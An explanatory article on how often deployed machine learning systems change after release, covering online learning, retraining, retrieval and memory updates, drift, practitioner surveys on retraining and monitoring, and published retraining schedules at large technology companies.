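# How often deployed machine learning systems update themselves

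## What does it mean for a deployed system to update itself?

Machine learning systems are programs that get their behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. They rank search results, flag suspicious payments, forecast demand, score hospital patients for risk and, in the case of language models, produce text. A developer trains such a system and then deploys it, or puts it into service. The world keeps changing after deployment. Some systems continue training while people use them, while others stay the same until an engineer, or a program that an engineer scheduled, replaces them with a newer version. People say that AI "learns from its users" in both cases, and also in several where nothing inside the model changes.

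### Training and use

The core of the system is a model, a formula full of adjustable numbers. These numbers are the weights, and they determine the model's outputs. Suppose a shop has a very small fraud detector with two inputs: *a*, which is 1 if the delivery address is new and 0 otherwise, and *n*, the number of payments the card has made in the past hour. The model computes

z = −6 + 1.5a + 0.8n

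score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the chance of fraud. With weights of −6, 1.5 and 0.8, an order to a new address on a card with five recent payments gives z = −6 + 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = −0.5 and a score of 0.38.

Training sets the weights. It runs the calculation above, called the forward pass, measures how far the score is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the order turned out to be fraud, the right answer was 1. One training step (with a step size of 0.01 and the usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions) raises the 0.8 weight to about 0.83 and slightly changes the other two, so the same order would now score 0.42. Training repeats this over a large set of past cases.

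When a model is in use, only the forward pass runs, and the forward pass has no step that changes the model's weights. *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production* (Denneman, 2024) explains that a language model answers every question with the same weights and learns nothing from the questions. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called frozen. A deployed model stays frozen unless somebody builds a second process to train it.

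A frozen model can still change its answer from one minute to the next, because its inputs change. If the card in the example makes three more payments, *n* goes from 5 to 8 and the score rises to 0.87, although the weights stay the same. In *Streaming-First Infrastructure for Real-Time ML*, the engineer Chip Huyen describes a similar ride-sharing fraud detector that uses a card's most recent transactions. Such a change probably looks like learning to a customer whose card is suddenly blocked.

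There are good reasons to leave a deployed model's weights unchanged. Training requires correct answers, which often arrive late. For example, a cardholder may take weeks to notice and dispute a payment. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, one of whom, at a small finance company, said the answers took two weeks or more and sometimes never arrived. Training also costs money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) includes computing, energy, expert time for maintaining the model, and collecting and cleaning data among the costs. New weights also need new safety and accuracy tests, because earlier results apply only to the weights that were tested.

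A system that updates itself may also learn bad lessons. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* argues that if a language model updated on every piece of user feedback, hostile users could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the research aim of learning from a sequence of new data without losing earlier abilities.

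### Drift

The case for changing a model anyway rests on drift, the tendency of the world to move away from the training data. Write x for the inputs and y for the correct output. P(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) gives the probability of each correct output for a given input. Their product, P(x) × P(y|x), is the full joint distribution P(x, y) of inputs and answers. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, compares two moments, t and t + w:

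- Data drift: P_t(x) ≠ P_{t+w}(x)
- Concept drift: P_t(y|x) ≠ P_{t+w}(y|x)

An app that estimates driving times can face two kinds of drift. Suppose a local factory moves to an early shift, and the app gets many more requests for trips at five in the morning. Each trip takes as long as before, but the mix of requests has changed. This is data drift, and it makes the estimates less accurate if the training data included few trips at that hour. Later the city turns a traffic lane into a bus lane, and a drive at eight o'clock that used to take 25 minutes now takes 40. This is concept drift, because the correct answer to the same request has changed.

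Writers use the two terms loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, are much stricter, and use each term only when one of P(x) and P(y|x) changes and the other does not. The distinction matters in practice because software can detect a change in P(x) from the inputs alone, but needs correct answers to detect a change in P(y|x). Pham and colleagues report that many tools described as concept drift detectors monitor only the inputs, on the assumption that both kinds of drift occur together. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running these systems, also lists "concept drift" as a reason to retrain but then describes a shift in the inputs. A tool that monitors only the inputs would not detect the effect of the bus lane unless drivers also changed their habits.

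### Six ways behaviour can change after release

Online learning, which Huyen prefers to call "continual learning", is the most literal form of self-updating. The model keeps training while it serves users, and new weights reach them within minutes or hours without a person deciding to release them. Updating after every example suits very few companies, according to Huyen. Where updates are frequent, engineers usually wait for a batch of perhaps 500 or 1,000 examples.

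Retraining means producing new weights from newer data and then deciding whether to deploy them. A team may retrain every night but deploy only once a month. Each run saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which engineers can test, deploy or restore. Some teams retrain from scratch. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, gives the example of a new model trained on 30 percent old data and 70 percent recent data, and notes that standard versions of some popular methods, such as random forests, can only be retrained this way. Incremental training, or warm start, instead begins from the current weights and uses only the newer data. Huyen (2022) estimates that a model on a monthly schedule might need three months of data to retrain from scratch, while daily incremental training needs only the last day's. Huyen also reports that the delivery company Grubhub cut its training costs 45-fold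 by switching to incremental training. Huyen's essay compares this with daily retraining from scratch, but the talk compares it with monthly retraining, so the figure deserves some caution.

When a team replaces a model with a new version, it usually changes the model's design as well as its weights. The team may add inputs or switch to a different kind of model, and then the old weights often no longer fit the new design.

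People can also change other parts of a deployed system while the model's weights stay fixed. Retrieval adds documents or records to the model's input when a question comes in, so a new document can produce a new answer. A memory feature adds stored notes or past conversations to the input in later sessions. Developers or customers can also edit a language model's standing instructions, or the thresholds and rules used with a predictive model.

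A system can change substantially while its model's weights stay fixed. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave frozen language models an external memory built from verdicts and corrections on earlier tasks. Mistral Large's success rate on a single attempt rose to 2.6 times that of a baseline with fixed retrieval, and the memory made 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks solvable. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) groups further training, retrieval, memory and reusable skills together as "adaptation". That grouping makes sense for choosing how to improve a product, but it is too coarse for asking how often systems update themselves, because these kinds of change differ in how fast they happen, who approves them and how easily people can reverse them.

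| Kind of change | What changes | What triggers it | How fast | Who approves it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | Weights, in small steps | A new batch of data from use | Minutes to hours | Nobody approves single updates; engineers set limits beforehand | Yes, by restoring a checkpoint, which also discards the good updates since |
| Scheduled or triggered retraining | Weights | A clock, new data, falling accuracy, a drift alarm or a request | Hourly to every few months, or less often | An engineer, or a pass mark that engineers set | Yes, by returning to the previous version |
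| Replacement by a new version | Weights and usually the design | A decision by the developer | Typically months or years apart | The developer; customers may have little say | Yes, while the old version remains available |
| New documents for retrieval | The collection of documents | An upload, an edit or an automatic import | As soon as the system can search the document | Whoever runs the collection, if anyone checks | Yes, by deleting the document |
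| Memory feature | Stored notes or conversations | A conversation or a correction | By the next session | Often nobody beforehand; some products let users review notes | Yes, by deleting the note, if someone finds it |
| Edited instructions or settings | Instruction text, thresholds, rules | A decision by a person | Minutes | The person who edits, or a reviewer | Yes, by restoring the old text |

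The last column needs a qualification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts a harmful document, which an operator can delete, with a harmful pattern in the weights, which nobody knows how to remove reliably. This contrast holds for removing one lesson while keeping the rest. An operator can also undo a bad update by rolling back to an earlier version, which works well enough if someone kept the checkpoint and notices the problem soon. After three weeks of online learning, however, rolling back also discards three weeks of useful adjustments.

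### One fraud detector, six changes

The phone shop from the earlier example starts the year with its fraud detector's weights frozen. Before a January sale, a fraud analyst lowers the score at which the shop refuses an order from 0.9 to 0.8 and adds a rule that holds large gift-card purchases for inspection. Orders that would have gone through in December now fail, even though the detector's weights haven't changed. Real fraud teams make similar changes. For example, the payments company Stripe advises customers of Radar, its fraud-screening product, to refine their block rules and lists repeatedly.

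In February the shop starts retraining. A program collects the orders whose outcome is now known, trains a new model overnight and compares it with the old one. Stripe is again a real counterpart. In its documentation for custom fraud models, it promises to retrain a business's model as the catalogue, customers and fraud patterns change. An older announcement, Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, describes Stripe as "training and evaluating" new models daily but does not give the number that went into service.

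By summer the two-input formula has reached its limits, so the shop replaces it with a neural network that takes hundreds of inputs. The formula was a logistic regression, the kind of simple model Radar started with. Stripe's *How we built it* describes Radar's later moves to more complex designs, each with a jump in performance.

The shop then adds a language model that reads the held orders and recommends whether to release them. It retrieves text from a folder of fraud bulletins. When a bulletin arrives about thieves who ship to parcel lockers, the recommendations for locker orders change that afternoon. The shop also switches on a memory feature. When an employee corrects the model about a school that buys thirty phones every September, the software saves a note. The school's next order goes through without trouble, but a thief who learns of the note could pose as the school.

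Suppose an engineer at an online shop proposes online learning for its fraud-scoring model, so that every confirmed fraud updates the weights within the hour. The model would have few recent frauds to learn from. Stripe puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000, so a shop with 2,000 orders a day would see about two frauds daily, and would learn of many of them weeks later. The model's outputs also affect the data its next version trains on, which is called a feedback loop. When the model blocks an order, nobody finds out whether the order was honest, so the next round of training data lacks that case. Nightly retraining has the same problem, but gives a person more time to catch it.

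### Who makes the change

From outside, an automated retraining pipeline can look just like a system that updates itself. In the pipeline Google Cloud's guide describes, a trigger starts the run and software checks the new data. If the format is wrong, the run stops so that engineers can investigate. Otherwise the software trains a new model, tests it against the one in service, and checks that accuracy holds up across groups such as customers in different regions. The new model then goes through a trial on live traffic before it takes over. Engineers call this continuous training, but the name is misleading, as the data company Snowflake concedes, because the training runs only when triggered.

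Google Cloud's automated pipeline retrains a model and deploys it automatically. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed also automated retraining, but they reviewed the results themselves and supervised each step of the release from a small group of users to a larger one. "Automated retraining" therefore need not mean automated release, though eighteen interviews are too few to show how common this practice is.

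The arrangements would behave differently if all the engineers went away for a month. An online-learning system would have different weights by the end of the first day. A pipeline with automatic release would keep releasing new versions that met thresholds people had set earlier. A pipeline that needs human approval for each release would accumulate checkpoints, but users would have the same model all month. A memory feature would keep saving notes, but the underlying model would stay the same.

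Regulators also define self-updating in different ways. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers medical devices in the United States, "continuous learning" means that software puts changes to the model into effect automatically. If a step requires human input, action, review or decision, the change is manual. Two hospitals' models could therefore train on the same data every night, but only one would count as continuous learning if staff at the other had to trigger each update. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) use the term "adaptiveness" for a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while in use, which an AI system may or may not have. Read literally, this definition might include a memory feature, since it changes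 the behaviour of the whole system even though the weights stay the same.

Most disputes about how common self-updating is depend on this distinction between a system that changes itself and one that people change through an automated pipeline. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a newsletter article, shows how much the answer can depend on wording. It opens with the complaint that learning largely stops once a model is deployed, then counts more than 20 startups focused on continual learning. Both statements can be true because its definition of continual learning includes saved memories and revised instructions, often with a person approving the change. Similarly, a firm that retrains its models nightly and has an engineer approve each release could answer yes to "Do your models learn from new data?" and no to "Do your models update themselves?"

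Estimates of how often systems update also depend on whether one counts organisations, models or predictions. Shankar and colleagues found different retraining schedules for different models within the same organisation. If a company retrains one ranking model every day and has not touched its forty smaller models for a year, a survey of organisations may record it as retraining daily. A count of models would put the share retrained daily at one in 41, and a count of predictions could put it near 100 percent if the ranking model handles almost all the traffic.

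## How often do organisations say they retrain their models?

Few companies publish a record of when they update their models, so most evidence comes from asking the people who look after them. DataTalks.Club, an online community for data professionals, asked in its 2025–2026 survey, "How often do you retrain your models in production?" According to its *Machine Learning & MLOps* (MLOps means running machine learning in production), 48% of respondents don't retrain, 28% retrain when performance drops, 20% retrain on a schedule such as weekly or monthly, and 4% use continuous or online learning.

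Those percentages probably describe very few people. The whole survey had 79 respondents, according to DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics*, and the largest group were data engineers, who build systems that move and store data and may never train a model. DataTalks.Club doesn't say how many people answered the retraining question, but the four shares exactly match 12, 7, 5 and 1 people out of 25. That total is an inference, but a plausible one, because the results for neighbouring questions fit groups of 26 to 29. If it is right, the 4% reporting continuous learning is one person. Even in a random sample of 25, sampling error would leave the true share that don't retrain anywhere from about 30% to 67%.

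The previous edition, DataTalks.Club's *AI, Data Engineering & MLOps Survey 2024–2025*, ran in December 2024 and January 2025 and had more respondents. *How Do Data Professionals Use MLOps Tools and Frameworks?* (Kuka, 2025) puts the number at over 200 and reports that 43.9% did not retrain their models, 28.6% retrained when performance fell, 23% retrained periodically and about 3.1% used continuous online learning. These percentages fit about 196 answers, which would mean that six people used continuous online learning. The rise from 44% to 48% in the share who did not retrain is not evidence of a real change between the two editions, because one person's answer moves the later figure by four points.

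A more serious problem is that some respondents had nothing to retrain. In the 2024–2025 edition of DataTalks.Club's *Machine Learning & MLOps*, 25% had no model in production. Asked how often they retrain, these people would naturally answer "we don't". If all of them did, they would account for 25 of the 44 percentage points, and only about 25% of the respondents with a model would be leaving it unchanged. In 2025–2026, when 17% had no model, the same calculation lowers the share from 48% to 37%. Nobody knows how many people without a model answered this way, so these surveys don't establish that almost half of deployed models are never retrained.

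### Older and larger surveys

In May 2019, the data scientist Ethan Rosenthal posted a survey to a private Slack group and on Twitter, asking how often "the majority of models" at respondents' companies got retrained. *Production Machine Learning Survey Results* (Rosenthal, 2019) reports answers from 40 people. The most common was "Randomly", followed by "Monthly". Companies that retrained by hand mostly did so at random times, while those with an automatic job did so at a fixed frequency. Rosenthal had expected other companies to have automated retraining by then, but many had not. The sample is too small and too old to compare with the DataTalks.Club figures, but "randomly" is a useful answer that later surveys did not offer. Some people who now tick "when performance drops" might have chosen it.

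*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, a larger academic survey by Zimelewicz, Alves and colleagues, asked about automation instead of frequency. It collected 188 complete responses from 25 countries between January and April 2022. The survey asked whether respondents followed MLOps practices and gave an example: "do you have an automated pipeline to retrain and deploy your ML models?" Of the 168 who answered, 71% said no. These could include people who regularly retrain models by hand, so the figure is weak evidence of how many teams retrain. The yes answers are also hard to interpret, because a team could follow some other MLOps practice and have no retraining pipeline.

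The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 71% figure, 70.7% to 71.1%, is far too narrow for 168 answers. Zimelewicz and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated samples from their data, and the interval matches the uncertainty in the average of those simulations. An ordinary interval would be about 64% to 78%, and even that would assume a random sample.

Another estimate of automation is much lower, probably because of differences in wording. Only 7% of respondents in each DataTalks.Club edition described their organisation as "advanced", which the later edition describes as including automated retraining, automated releases and clear ownership. Respondents had to claim several practices to count as advanced, but only one to answer yes to Zimelewicz and colleagues' question.

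All these surveys reached only people who saw an invitation. A financial regulator can instead choose whom to survey from a list of firms, and at least one has collected figures on retraining. Between February and May 2025, the Reserve Bank of India (2025), the country's central bank, surveyed 612 of the banks and other financial institutions it supervises, which together held close to 90% of the sector's assets. Only 127 were using or developing AI, and 37% of these (about 47) reported periodic retraining.

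This is probably the best sample of the group, but the 37% is hard to interpret. Most respondents relied largely on fixed rules, which have no weights to retrain, and on moderately complex machine learning models. Some had systems still in development. An institution that retrains only when something goes wrong may also not have counted that as periodic retraining. So not all of the remaining 63% were neglecting their models, and the survey results don't show how many were.

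### Who would notice a drop?

Teams that retrain when performance drops must first detect the drop. In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 23% of whom said they did not monitor their deployed systems. Respondents named retraining, sometimes triggered automatically, as a remedy for falling performance and drift, but the published results don't include how often they used it.

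The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's State of Production ML surveys also leave out retraining frequency. Monitoring was the most common production challenge in both editions. It was selected by 45% in *The State of Production ML in 2024* (2024), which had 177 responses, and by 42% in *The State of Production ML in 2025* (2025), which had 135. While the 2025 survey was still open, a newsletter from the institute put the share of organisations without any monitoring at about 40%, up ten points in a year. The final report's chart of monitoring tools appears to leave out people who use none, so it can't confirm the interim figure.

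| Survey | Who answered | Monitoring result |
|---|---|---|
| Zimelewicz and colleagues, 2022 | 160 practitioners | 33% said that fewer than a fifth of deployed projects had monitoring |
| Kuka, 2024–2025 | Data professionals, including many who deploy no models | 58% did not monitor |
| DataTalks.Club, 2025–2026 | Probably about 27 data professionals | 30% did not monitor |
| Naveed and colleagues, published 2025 | 91 practitioners | 23% did not monitor |
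| Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety, 2025, interim | Practitioners who had answered so far | About 40% of organisations had no monitoring |
| RBI, 2025 | 127 financial institutions using or developing AI | 21% monitored drift and 14% monitored performance in real time |

Differences in who took part explain much of the spread from 23% to 58%. Naveed and colleagues found most of their participants by messaging people with relevant experience on LinkedIn, and recruited the other 28 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. People who monitor their models are probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about monitoring. In Kuka's results, by contrast, 38.5% of respondents deployed no models, so many of the 58% had nothing to monitor.

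A team can also monitor a model without checking whether its predictions are right. Prometheus and Grafana, the most common tools in both DataTalks.Club editions, are general-purpose programs for collecting and displaying measurements. Engineers use them to track response times and memory use as well as model performance. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) ran seven focus groups for *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* because they found so little evidence on what practitioners record.

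Teams without monitoring may still learn of a drop in performance from complaints, and 9% of respondents to Naveed and colleagues' survey relied on user feedback as their monitoring method. Complaints work for a translation tool that starts producing nonsense but work badly for a credit model that begins turning down good applicants, since a rejected applicant can't tell that last year's model would have approved the loan. Even with monitoring, finding and fixing a problem can be slow, and about 40% of participants in the same survey needed at least three days.

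In the RBI's figures, 37% of the institutions retrain periodically and 21% monitor drift, so at least 16% retrain without monitoring drift. Those institutions must be retraining on a schedule or when somebody judges it necessary.

### How engineers pick a schedule

Surveys rarely cover why a team retrains weekly rather than monthly. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, which draws on interviews with 18 engineers in 2021 and 2022, gives the best account of how teams choose. Their schedules ranged from hourly, for recommendations at a large company, to every few months, at a business that makes website-building software. Researchers have published methods for choosing a schedule, but none of the engineers reported using a scientific procedure, and one at a financial technology company described the choice as "finger to the wind".

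Convenience had more influence on how often teams retrained. A cybersecurity company retrained daily so that one job could process new data and update the model, without a separate schedule to manage. This also kept models from being more than a day out of date. The recommendation engineer said a training run took three to four hours, so the team started the next one as soon as the last finished. That is six to eight runs a day, although the paper lists the schedule as hourly. Rosenthal's previous employer had aimed for daily retraining "simply because we could", as its data was small, and because retraining daily revealed errors in the data sooner.

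A team's schedule may therefore reflect its computing jobs more than how quickly its predictions get worse. With the same fraud problem, one company could retrain daily and another monthly because the first has a faster pipeline. The average schedule in a survey is therefore not a good measure of how often practitioners think models need new weights.

Labelling also limits how often a team can retrain, because training needs examples with correct answers. A marketing analytics company in the study by Shankar and colleagues hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. A small language-processing company spent two to three years setting up a way for people to label live data as often as possible.

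When performance does drop, organisations may not retrain first. At the same language-processing company, a model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many English spellings. The engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings, because retraining would have meant going back through the training data and relabelling it. This fixed the problem without changing the model's weights. Several other engineers patched their systems in this way, and one thought it too risky to remove the old rules even after the model had improved.

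Alerts don't always lead to action either. The recommendation engineer ignored most of them and estimated that 90% needed no immediate response. A survey respondent with a similar system could truthfully tick both "we monitor our models" and "we retrain when performance drops", even though most alerts would lead to no action.

These interviews can't show how many organisations retrain, because Shankar and colleagues recruited only people whose jobs included regular retraining. They started with their own professional contacts and later advertised in online communities.

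### Who answers, and what they mean by "retrain"

None of these surveys used a random sample of organisations or models. Zimelewicz and colleagues explain that random sampling is hard because nobody has a reliable picture of the whole population of machine learning practitioners. They sent their questionnaire to partner companies and shared it on social media, and 72 of the 175 people who gave a country were in Brazil. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, 35% of respondents lived in Pakistan. The Institute for Ethical AI Alignment & Safety's *State of Production ML reports* page states that its respondents were self-selected and don't represent practitioners in general.

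Two surveys from the same winter suggest how much results can depend on who answers. Both asked about software that automatically tests and releases new code, known as CI/CD. In the Institute's 2024 survey, which closed in January 2025, 69% said their organisation had it for machine learning. In the DataTalks.Club survey, which ended the same month, 50% did not use it. The questions differed slightly, but the difference in audience probably mattered more. Machine learning engineers made up 44% of the Institute's practitioners, while DataTalks.Club's *Respondent Demographics* for 2024–2025 lists only 14%, and 35% of its respondents were at entry level. A gap of about 19 points on a fairly concrete question suggests that a figure such as "44% don't retrain" could easily change by as much with a different audience.

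Respondents without a model explain little of the low figure for online learning. Excluding them, a quarter of the 2024–2025 survey's respondents, raises the share only from 3% to about 4%, even if everyone who chose "continuous" had a model. That share represents around six people, and some of them may not do online learning at all. Vendors use "continuous training" loosely, so a respondent with an automatic nightly retraining job could reasonably have chosen "continuous".

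Other answers are just as ambiguous. DataTalks.Club asked "how often", but most of the options it offered were reasons for retraining, so a bank that retrains daily and one that retrains twice a year would both choose "on a schedule". It is also unclear whether a retrained model counts if nobody deploys it. A model's age doesn't show how often it is retrained either. The engineer at the website-building company said that some models had been around for six or seven years, yet the company retrained every few months, so a seven-year-old model there may have had weights that were only a few months old.

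Language models also make the answers harder to interpret, because many companies use a vendor's model. In the Institute's 2025 survey, 59% of respondents worked with language models. A company that sends its customers' questions to OpenAI can truthfully say it never retrains, even though OpenAI replaces the model behind the service. A factory whose inspection model has had the same weights since 2021 could give the same answer.

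Finally, one respondent often has to answer questions about many models. More than half of the respondents to the Institute's 2025 survey had at least ten in production. Rosenthal's question about "the majority of models" is clear about which models to consider, though it hides any exceptions. The other surveys let respondents decide which model to describe, and they may choose the most important, the newest or one that recently caused trouble. Pipeline logs, which Google's researchers have studied, avoid this problem because they record each model's training runs and releases separately.

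## How often do the largest technology companies replace their models?

The largest published study of machine learning pipeline logs is Google's *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Xin, Miao and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 3,000 pipelines that trained over 450,000 models in about four months. Hundreds of teams ran them, for products including advertising, maps and video recommendations. All the pipelines used TensorFlow Extended, Google's software that runs and logs every step from importing data to deploying a model.

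Xin and colleagues kept only pipelines that had deployed at least one model, which excludes experiments that never led to a product. A model that a team deployed years earlier and never retrained would also be missing, because the logs would contain no training run for it. The study is good evidence of how often Google's active pipelines train and deploy models, but not of how many of Google's models are never updated.

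### Seven models a day, or one

The pipelines trained seven models a day on average, but most trained about one. A few very busy pipelines raised the average. About 1.12% trained more than 100 models a day, and the busiest trained close to 1,000.

Dividing 450,000 models by 3,000 pipelines, and then by the 36 days the average pipeline was active, gives about four models per pipeline per day instead of seven. The figure of seven is probably an average of the pipelines' daily rates, which gives a pipeline that ran for three busy days the same weight as one that ran for four months.

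Even within one pipeline, the number of models trained can overstate how often a product gets new weights. A pipeline that trains seven models a day may be training seven candidates for one release. Many pipelines trained several models side by side on the same data so that engineers could compare them on live traffic. Engineers also reran training after changing the code. In 57% of cases, two consecutive runs shared more than three quarters of their data batches.

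### Trained but not deployed

Most of these models never reached users. Xin and colleagues write in their introduction that one retraining in four leads to a deployment, but they later report that about 80% of runs do not, which would mean one in five does. The first figure matches their finding that an average of about three undeployed runs fell between consecutive deployments. That average would exclude runs before a pipeline's first deployment or after its last, which may explain the discrepancy. If the 80% figure is right, the 450,000 models led to about 90,000 deployments, or 30 per pipeline.

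A pipeline's deployments came about 40 hours apart on average. This is longer than the 14 hours you would expect from seven runs a day with one in four deployed, because fast pipelines have the most effect on average runs per day and slow ones on the average wait. For example, if one pipeline deploys ten times a day and another once every four days, they average about five deployments a day, but their average wait is 49 hours.

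A new model may go unused because it is no better than the current one, it fails a check, or the system that receives it limits how often it accepts new versions. Xin and colleagues looked for a main cause and did not find one. Shifts in the data and changes to the training code were about as common in deployed runs as in undeployed ones. They ruled out release limits because training took 168 hours on average, far longer than the 40 hours between deployments. That argument is weak because runs can overlap. If a team starts a week-long run every day, a new model is ready every day, and a limit of one release every two days would leave half of the models unused.

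About half the pipelines included automatic checks of the data or the model that could block a release. The teams running the other half may have checked their models in some other way. The study doesn't report how often a person approved a release, so readers can't tell how many of the 90,000 deployments were fully automatic.

### Facebook's schedules in 2018

Google's study gives no training frequencies for individual products, but *Applied Machine Learning at Facebook* (Hazelwood, Bird and colleagues, 2018) lists how often seven of the company's services trained their models and roughly how much computing capacity each used to make predictions.

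| Service | Task | Training frequency | Length of a run | Capacity for predictions (translation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding and ranking results | Hourly | A few hours | 10 |
| Sigma | Detecting spam, payment fraud and other anomalies | More than once a day | A few hours | 1 |
| News Feed | Ranking posts | Daily | Many hours | 100 |
| Language translation | Translating posts | Weekly | Days | 1 |
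| Speech recognition | Captioning videos | Weekly | Many hours | 1 |
| Lumos | Image understanding | Every several months | Many hours | 10 |
| Facer | Recognising users' friends in photos | After a set number of new photos | A few seconds | 10 |

The differences mostly make sense, since what people post and search for changes by the hour, while dogs look much the same in photos from year to year. Engineers retrained Facer's general face model only every few years because it was stable, but its small models for individual users retrained whenever enough new photos arrived.

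These frequencies are for training, not deployment. The News Feed model's weights probably changed more than once a day, though, because the model was also trained continuously online after the scheduled run.

Facebook's engineers also asked what would happen if the company could not train its models for a week, a month or six months. They asked because all the production graphics processors were in one data-centre region, where an accident could have stopped much of the training. Of the three services they examined, advertising was the most sensitive to delays in training. A one-day-old ads model was measurably worse than a one-hour-old one. Old News Feed models also measurably harmed that service, and the models that detect offensive content needed frequent training because people kept finding new ways around them.

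Hazelwood and colleagues did not publish the size of any of these losses. At Facebook's scale, a difference too small for any user to notice could be measurable and worth a lot of money. Part of the harm they describe also has little to do with stale weights, because losing a week of training would have hurt News Feed partly by preventing engineers from trying out new models.

### Schedules published since 2024

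Engineering papers from the past three years suggest that daily updates are now common for ranking and advertising. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn's engineers trained the earlier Feed model on three weeks of data and then updated it every day by incremental training. They designed its replacement, Feed SR, to be trained the same way. Feed SR now handles most Feed traffic on a site with 1.2 billion members. However, its main test results exclude incremental training, which the engineers had tried only on a small share of traffic, so it is unclear whether most members were already getting a model with daily updates.

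*LiRank* (2024) describes earlier LinkedIn tests of incremental training, in which each update used one day of data for the Feed and half a day for ads. Training time fell by 96% in both cases, and the models became slightly more accurate than ones trained once from scratch. Only about 6% of the pipelines in Google's study started from earlier weights. The practice may have spread since that study, or it may be more common in recommendation than elsewhere.

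Pinterest follows a similar routine for a model that produces numerical descriptions of users and ads for its ad-ranking system. According to *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025), engineers trained the model from scratch once, on data from a long period, and now update it daily from the last saved copy. Netflix trains a large recommendation model from scratch every month and fine-tunes it every day, according to an account summarised in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. The daily run also adds new titles, which the model could not otherwise recognise.

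Some advertising systems update faster. *TWICE* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a click on an ad will lead to a purchase or another action the advertiser wants. Every hour, the training job loads the previous checkpoint, trains only on records that have arrived since then, and saves a new checkpoint for ranking. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation* (2025) reports that Google's ads models also train continuously on recent data, but it doesn't give an interval.

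Large platforms also update some models on slower schedules. Snap's *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) presents models that estimate how the effect of a change differs from user to user. Snap trains them incrementally once a week on recently finished experiments. Hourly training would achieve little, because few experiments finish in any given hour.

A model that is updated daily can also lag behind current data. The click-prediction model in *X-split Argus* (2026) gets new weights every day, based on the latest three days of data. Because preparing the data, training and deploying take time, the newest events in its training data are one to two days old when it makes predictions. Its engineers chose the schedule after measuring how delay affected performance. For each extra day, up to four days, the model lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage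 over the system already in production.

In other systems, stored data changes fastest. Instagram's early ranking stage, which narrows about 1,000 candidate videos down for a slower model, relies on stored lists of numbers that describe each video. Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Layer* that Meta's older design deployed a full copy of the model every hour. Each deployment overwrote recent descriptions with older ones, so the feed briefly showed fewer new videos. The current design trains continuously and sends new descriptions to the live system every 15 seconds. The ad-ranking system in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) recalculates its description of a user whenever they click an ad, without changing any weights.

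Few of these papers explain who approves a release. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) does, for a model that helps a company choose hardware for its own AI training jobs. The model retrains every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 attempted jobs. When a run finishes, unless it was a test, the software redirects a pointer so that the live system loads the new model without a code change or waiting for an engineer.

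Companies publish more about training fraud models than about deploying them. Story's *Railyard*, an older engineering post from Stripe, describes the company training hundreds of new models each day across products that include fraud detection and retrying failed payments. In 2023, Stripe announced that a redesign had cut the training time of its main fraud model by over 85%, to less than two hours. It said this let engineers run several experiments in one working day, but did not say how often it deploys a new version.

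These examples are probably faster than average even for large companies. Engineers tend to write papers about systems that handle heavy traffic or earn a lot of money, which are also the systems most worth updating. Instagram alone runs more than 1,000 models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025). The 15-second updates belong to one ranking stage in one part of the app, and are weak evidence of how often the other models are updated.

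### Counting organisations, models or predictions

These schedules are compatible with surveys in which more than 40% of respondents don't retrain at all, because a survey gives a small firm's employee the same weight as an engineer at Instagram.

| Group | Models | New version deployed | Predictions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 small firms with one model each | 60 | Never | 0.6 million |
| 39 medium-sized firms with ten models each | 390 | Monthly | 39 million |
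| One large platform: its busiest models | 50 | Daily | 10,000 million |
| The same platform: its other models | 500 | Every three months | 500 million |

A survey of these organisations would show that 60% never retrain and only 1% deploy any model daily, while a count of models would show that 6% never change and 5% change daily. But the models that change daily make about 95% of all predictions, using versions deployed less than a day earlier, and those that never change make fewer than one in 10,000.

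The 95% depends on how often the platform replaces its busiest models. If it replaced them every 40 hours, the average gap in Google's logs, each would be less than a day old for 24 of every 40 hours, and the share would fall to about 57%. With weekly replacements, it would be about 14%. The share also depends on whether a model's age is counted from when it enters service or from the date of its training data. If the busiest models had the same delay as the one in *X-split Argus*, new versions could enter service every day, but their training data would always be at least a day old.

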